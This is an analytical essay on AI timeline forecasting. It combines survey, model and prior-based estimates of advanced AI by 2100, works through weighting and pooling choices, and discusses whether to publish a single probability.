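Three forecasters could agree on every trend until 2036 and still give probabilities of 44%, 62% and 81% for advanced AI by 2100. No measurement made before 2036 would show which was right. The modeller has to estimate the long-run growth rate of effective computation by guessing how far chips can improve, what share of the economy people will spend on AI, and how many useful ideas remain.

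Rapid early growth in computation can make the later hazard very low. If companies increase computation ten-billion-fold in twenty years without building advanced AI, they will have tested most of the amounts they can afford for a long time. A forecaster who thinks computation is the main obstacle should then expect a long wait, but one who thinks the obstacle is a missing idea has less reason to change the hazard, because finding ideas depends less directly on the size of the largest training run.

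### How modellers set the tail

Modellers often replace the tail of a model's forecast with their own judgement. Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by late 2030 and a 90% chance by 2062. After allowing for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages, he puts the 50% date less than two years later, in mid-2032, and the 90% date 23 years later, in 2085.

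If we assume a constant hazard after the median, the model's dates imply about a 99% chance of an Automated Coder by 2100, and his own dates imply about 94%. His probability of not getting one this century is therefore more than four times the model's. The 94% figure would be too high for HLMI, which is a much harder milestone.

His colleagues made similar adjustments. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides, leaving a 6% chance that there is no AGI even in 2050. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in 2026, thought that nearly 90% by January 2035 was too confident for an Automated Coder and lowered it to 80%, which roughly doubled the probability of a later date. (By then the group was forecasting what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed progress.)

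Forecasts for superintelligence have even longer tails. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, while Lifland's dates were 2028 and 2165. Both are best known for expecting powerful AI soon, but both gave more than a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive by 2100.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nearly everyone should have a wide distribution like these. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and many of them are very unsure. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. In a set of leading estimates from 2023, all had at least 50 years between their 10% and 90% dates. Ord suggests that averaging the distributions of a few experts who disagree would give a respectable forecast.

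His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. He means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Counting from 2026, the 90% date is 2126. With a constant hazard from the median to that date, the probability by 2100 is

1 − 0.5 × (0.1/0.5)^(62/88) = 84%

The argument for a broad range is strong, but it doesn't determine how broad the range should be. If Ord had put the top of his range at 60 years instead of 100, the same method would give a 94% probability of advanced AI by 2100. With a top of 200 years, it would give 71%. All three ranges are wide and have a median of 2038, and the next ten years of AI progress could fit any of them equally well.

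## Combining surveys, models and judgement into one figure

The steps so far give about 77% for HLMI and 46% for FAOL from the 2023 ESPAI, 80% for AGI from LEAP, 78% from biological anchors and 20% from Davidson's prior. A forecaster can't average these figures yet, because they refer to different events, start from different years and rest on different assumptions about the world.

### Matching the events

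Karnofsky puts figures like these in one table and treats them all as probabilities of transformative AI. If anything, this makes the figures slightly too low, since most of the events they describe are harder to achieve than transformative AI.

That covers differences in capability, but not the delay between a capability and its effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI capability first exists, when companies have built it into widely used products, and when it starts to change society measurably. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories started using electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AI's "diffusion gap" as the time between the first system that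 could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them.

Suppose society changes 30 years after HLMI arrives. For the change to come by 2100, HLMI has to arrive by 2070. The 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so with a constant hazard between those dates the probability is

1 − 0.5 × 0.4^(23/63) = 64%

instead of 77%. With a ten-year delay it is 73%.

AI could spread much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that very capable systems might help deploy themselves. AI could also transform society before it can do every task, as LEAP's experts seem to expect. In that case, the HLMI figure would be too low. The delay doesn't belong in a forecast of only when machines will be able to do the work.

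The estimates need a smaller correction for their start dates. Davidson's 20% and Cotra's 78% both count from 2020. Adjusting for the time that has passed without advanced AI lowers them to about 17% and 77% as of 2026.

### Disruption to science

The HLMI figure applies only if science continues without major disruption. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a disruption, and a 40% chance of HLMI by 2100 if the disruption occurs, would lower the figure from 77% to 73%. The table shows the result for other assumptions.

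| Chance of disruption | 60% if it occurs | 40% if it occurs | 20% if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| 25% | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| 50% | 69% | 59% | 49% |

The 40% is easy to choose too casually. It only fits a catastrophe that destroys much of the world's knowledge or industry, or one from which science recovers very slowly. If a disaster halts research and researchers then resume where they stopped, the rest of the curve moves later by the length of the halt. A ten-year halt lowers the figure for 2100 from 77% to 73%, and a 30-year halt lowers it to 64%. Lowering it to 40% would take a halt of about 59 years.

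The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a disruption. Sarma and colleagues say that a new "AI winter", a period in which research slows down, could result from a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or government regulation. Respondents should already have allowed for a technical plateau, because research can reach one without any disruption to science. Tighter credit is harder to classify. The correction should include only what the respondents left out, and we don't know exactly what that was.

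### Deliberate delay

People might also slow AI down on purpose. It isn't clear whether ESPAI respondents would have counted a ban on AI research as a "major negative disruption" to science, since a ban could leave every other field unaffected. AI Futures Project explicitly assumes in its 2026 forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, because the group considers this more informative than guessing how much anyone will slow it down. A reader who wants a forecast of the actual future has to estimate that slowdown separately.

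Events in 2026 show that deliberate slowing is possible. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for the industry to coordinate the speed of AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. But President Trump promised the same month never to "stifle" AI. We can't infer from these events how likely a long slowdown is, because a company can pause for two weeks by itself, while a delay long enough to matter for 2100 would need many companies and governments to cooperate for decades.

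Suppose governments held AI research to half its normal speed from 2030 onward. The 70 years to 2100 would then contain only 35 years' worth of progress, and the probability by 2100 would be the one that the original curve gives for 2065, or 62%. If the forecaster puts the chance of such a policy at 25%, her figure becomes

0.75 × 77% + 0.25 × 62% = 73%

Even a fairly high chance of a drastic policy therefore lowers the 2100 probability by only about four percentage points. The effect on nearer dates is much larger. If the slowdown is certain, for example, the 50% date moves from 2047 to 2064.

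The people who answered the FAOL question could already allow for both wars and regulation, so their 46% needs neither correction.

### Karnofsky's estimate in full

Karnofsky's 2021 table has three rows that give a probability of advanced AI for each date.

| Input | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
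| Davidson's priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| His conclusion | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

The survey row comes from the HLMI answers in the 2016 ESPAI. Karnofsky notes that a minority of respondents answered slightly different questions and gave much later dates, but he doesn't include those dates in the row.

He states no weights and may not have used any. We can still look for weights that reproduce his conclusion. With 42.5% each on the survey and biological anchors and 15% on the priors, the average for 2100 is

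0.425 × 70% + 0.425 × 80% + 0.15 × 20% = 67%

For 2060, a straight line between the biological anchors figures gives about 53%, and the same weights give an average of 46%. For 2036, the weights give at least 14%. All three results are close to the figures he wrote.

Other weights also produce two thirds. The priors need a weight of 7% if the survey gets all the remaining weight, and 22% if biological anchors gets it. So if Karnofsky was averaging, he gave the priors between 7% and 22%, but we can infer almost nothing from his conclusion about how he divided the rest. Equal weights on all three rows would have given 57%.

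Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 fits a lower weight on the priors, about 4% if the survey and biological anchors count equally. But that weight also gives 73% by 2100. He may have been more cautious about the end of the century, or he may have rounded.

### Choosing the weights

Karnofsky objects to relying only on AI researchers, which he compares to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. This is a reason to limit the weight given to the survey, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be.

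80,000 Hours reviews the forecasts of five groups: heads of AI companies, published AI researchers, the forecasters on Metaculus, the XPT's superforecasters and Samotsvety. Each group has an obvious weakness. Company heads, for instance, see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they have products to sell. The review puts "some weight on all the groups" but doesn't say how much. It concludes, without giving a probability, that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, although many experts expect it much later.

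Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much to trust AI researchers relative to superforecasters on this question. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". Any set of weights is therefore a judgement, and a forecaster should publish the weights she uses so that readers can substitute their own.

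A linear pool and the geometric mean of odds give nearly the same result for Karnofsky's inputs. With weights of 42.5%, 42.5% and 15%, the linear pool gives 67% and the geometric mean gives 68%. With equal weights, both give 57%. The methods diverge when one input is extreme, as the table shows for lower values of the prior.

| Prior by 2100 | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 68% |
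| 2% | 64% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 64% | 48% |

Some published estimates are this extreme. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, break the arrival of AGI into a series of necessary steps, including social and political ones, and multiply their probabilities. They define AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is close to HLMI. The 2023 ESPAI curve gives HLMI about 44% by 2043. If we take their estimate to be 0.5% and weight the two equally, a linear pool gives 22% and the geometric mean of odds gives 6%. (A careful comparison would first remove wars and similar events from their list, since the HLMI question excludes them.)

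Forecasters can also combine judgements by multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for advanced AI, which lets readers dispute each step. But small changes to each probability can greatly change the total. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, while ten at 80% give 11%. Each probability must also assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. If researchers had already found the right algorithms and made them cheap to run, companies would probably rush to build the factories, so that step should get a higher probability than it would on its own. The total will be too low if forecasters forget this, or if AI could arrive by a route that skips one of the steps.

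### Should a prior be averaged in?

Karnofsky lists Davidson's figures under the heading "Angles on the burden of proof", separately from the survey and biological anchors. In the Cold Takes post that explains this heading, he describes a prior as a starting point that further evidence can change. On this view, a forecaster should start at 20% and update, rather than average the estimates.

To raise the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 20% to two thirds, the evidence must multiply the odds by 8, from 1 to 4 up to 2 to 1. This means that what we know about AI must be eight times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't. Going from 13% to 50% for 2060 takes a factor of 6.7, and going from 8% to 10% for 2036 takes only about 1.3.

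The survey alone probably could not supply a factor of 8, because researchers might well have given similar dates even if AI were still centuries away. Suppose the chance of their giving such dates is 60% if AI arrives by 2100 and 30% if it doesn't. The survey then doubles the odds, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. To reach two thirds, the forecaster also needs other evidence, such as the falling cost of computation and what AI systems can already do, and she has to believe that this evidence is much more likely if AI arrives by 2100 than if it doesn't. Someone who thinks current methods are a dead end won't believe that.

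Karnofsky's own argument is less demanding. He observes that Davidson's probabilities are lower than his but "not much lower", and infers that the burden of proof isn't enormous. This is convincing for 2036, but a factor of 8 for 2100 is a substantial burden, though far from impossible to meet.

A different problem with averaging in the prior is that it double-counts the failure to build AGI since 1956. AI researchers and Cotra already knew about this failure, so their estimates take it into account.

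There is one good reason to average anyway. Surveys and models could turn out to be worthless as guides to 2100, and then the prior would be the best estimate left. If a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance of this, and trusts the survey and biological anchors equally otherwise, she should calculate

0.85 × 75% + 0.15 × 20% = 67%

which is the same sum as before. The weight on the prior now has a clear meaning, as the chance that the other methods tell us nothing. *My AI Opinions* makes a similar allowance when it gives some probability to dates after 2045 because its author might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and because some intelligent people expect AI to develop like any other technology.

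The prior depends on what we choose to count. Davidson counts years of AI research. Karnofsky also considers an argument, based on counting centuries, against his broader claim that this may be the most important century in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If our future is as long as our past, a randomly chosen century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that this century isn't a random one, because the world economy has grown more in the past 200 years than in all earlier history. But he accepts that his own figure of 15% to 30% is still about a hundred times higher than general considerations of this kind support, and that evidence about AI has to make up the difference.

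Economic history gives another starting point. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while transformative AI might make it grow by 100% a year or more. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable ground for doubting forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. But he also points out that growth has sped up over the longer run, and that projecting this acceleration forward gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. A forecaster can therefore find a reasonable prior on either side of Karnofsky's estimate, which is a good reason not to give any single prior a large weight.

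### Counting the same evidence twice

If the survey and biological anchors were independent, we could update the 20% prior on each in turn. Going from 20% to the survey's 70% multiplies the odds by 9.3, and going from 20% to biological anchors' 80% multiplies them by 16. Together they would raise the odds 149-fold, from 1:4 to about 37:1, a probability of 97%. Nobody seems to defend this result, and Karnofsky's two thirds is lower than either estimate.

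The inputs are far from independent. The people who build models know what the surveys found, and many AI researchers have read about the models. One of Davidson's three ways of counting trials uses computation, the same quantity that Cotra's curve is based on. Both of their reports came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run. He discloses this in his table and notes that outside experts reviewed the work. For example, machine-learning researchers reviewed biological anchors, and academics who study probability reviewed Davidson's priors. Some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports. Reviewers can find mistakes in an argument, but their reviews don't make reports from one group of colleagues independent evidence. Karnofsky agrees with critics who find the discussion of these topics too small, homogeneous and insular.

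Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts may also share errors because forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles and have some of the same incentives. They add that forecasts can affect what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, then became a target that the industry planned around. If forecasts of early AGI attract money and researchers, they may partly fulfil themselves, and several that came true for this reason would not count as separate confirmations.

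As with survey respondents, shared errors limit how much averaging helps. Suppose two methods both give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and each has a typical error of 1 in the natural logarithm of its odds. If their errors are independent, the typical range around the average is 60% to 86%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the range is 54% to 89%, hardly narrower than the 52% to 89% for one method alone.

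Forecasters can group related estimates, assign each group a weight, and divide that weight among the estimates in the group. Otherwise, a forecaster who finds three more surveys would give surveys much more influence without learning much that is new.

She can also group by theory instead of by source. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking at the models of technological change behind the forecasts rather than treating each forecast as a separate data point to average. They describe some experts who expect larger versions of current systems to be enough for AGI, some who expect that it will take targeted improvements, and some who think deep learning has fundamental limits. Suppose a forecaster gives these views weights of 35%, 35% and 30%, and thinks AGI has a 97%, 90% and 50% chance of arriving by 2100 if they are correct. (These numbers are invented.) Her figure is

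0.35 × 97% + 0.35 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 80%

Each view enters the sum once, however many papers express it. The drawback is that no survey of experts supplies the weights, so the whole calculation is her judgement.

### A combination for 2026

Repeating the procedure with newer inputs shows which choices matter most. For the ESPAI, we can average HLMI (73% after the correction for disruption) and FAOL (about 50% in the 2024 wave), and for biological anchors, Cotra's 78% and the 61% that results from the XPT superforecasters' inputs. We give half the weight to people's stated estimates, which is only one reasonable choice.

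| Input | By 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 61.5% | 25% |
| LEAP | 80% | 25% |
| Biological anchors | 69.5% | 35% |
| Davidson's prior, updated to 2026 | 17% | 15% |

The weighted average is 62%. Correcting the other inputs for elapsed time would change it by less than a point.

Changing one input at a time has a modest effect. The result is 65% without FAOL and 59% with FAOL as the only ESPAI figure. It is also 65% using only Cotra's version of biological anchors, and 59% using only the version with the superforecasters' inputs. The weight on the prior matters far more. The result is 70% with no weight on the prior and 52% with a weight of one third. The estimate therefore depends most on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that surveys and models are useless as guides to 2100, which can't be determined from the surveys and models themselves.

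The inputs still don't describe exactly the same event. Most describe something harder to achieve than transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, so 62% is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate for that target. It would be too high for FAOL, which is harder to achieve than what most of the inputs describe.

### Whether to state a figure at all

Karnofsky thinks we should act on such estimates even though no established field of experts supports them. He compares the situation to a slow-motion version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which each extra year of preparation is valuable and a scientific consensus might come too late. He worries that people who always wait for a consensus would miss some of the most important problems. He also argues that a specific public claim attracts criticism, so publishing an estimate is a good way to find its flaws.

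These are good arguments for taking advanced AI this century seriously, but they would be just as good if the figure were 50%. Karnofsky, for example, multiplies the two-thirds chance of transformative AI by at least a 50% chance that humans then stop being the main force in world events, and by at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation. The result is at least 17%. Starting from 57% would have given 14%, and it is hard to think of a decision that this difference would change.

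Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates. They decline to give a definitive date for AGI because such precision "would be misleading". They note that military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They add that a decision-maker can't learn from a bare probability whether a particular policy would change it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in the summary of the second *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare. They say AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and they attach no probabilities to these paths.

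Scenarios are a better basis for contingency plans than a figure for 2100, but governments still need probabilities because they have limited budgets and can't prepare equally for everything. A government that spends most of its money on one scenario is acting as if that scenario were likely or especially dangerous, and stating the probability would let others check whether the choice makes sense. AI Impacts makes the same point about policy in general, but suggests that the right response to its own rough estimates is often to study the issues urgently and more thoroughly, rather than to act on the exact numbers.

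Ord objects to single numbers in his essay for Forethought, mainly because people misunderstand them. If a forecaster gives a median date, most of her audience will expect the event in about that year and may dismiss her if it hasn't happened by then. A probability by 2100 avoids this misunderstanding but hides how likely the event is to come much sooner. Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds by 2100 includes a 50% chance by 2060, but someone who hears only the figure for 2100 could easily think the matter can wait until the 2080s. Giving probabilities for two or three dates, as Karnofsky did, solves most of this problem.

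Some critics hold that a guess about AGI is worse than no guess, because a percentage looks like a measurement. They have a point when someone reports 62% without explanation. The second digit means nothing if changing the weight on one input can move the result by ten points. But vague words can hide disagreement, since one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%.

A forecaster can avoid most of the false precision by rounding the figure and stating what it depends on. For the combination above, she could write that the chance of machines able to do nearly all human work by 2100 is about 60%, and that this allows for a small chance of a major disruption to science but not for a deliberate slowdown. She should add that other reasonable weights give 50% to 70%, and that most of this range comes from how much she trusts surveys and models about a date so far away.
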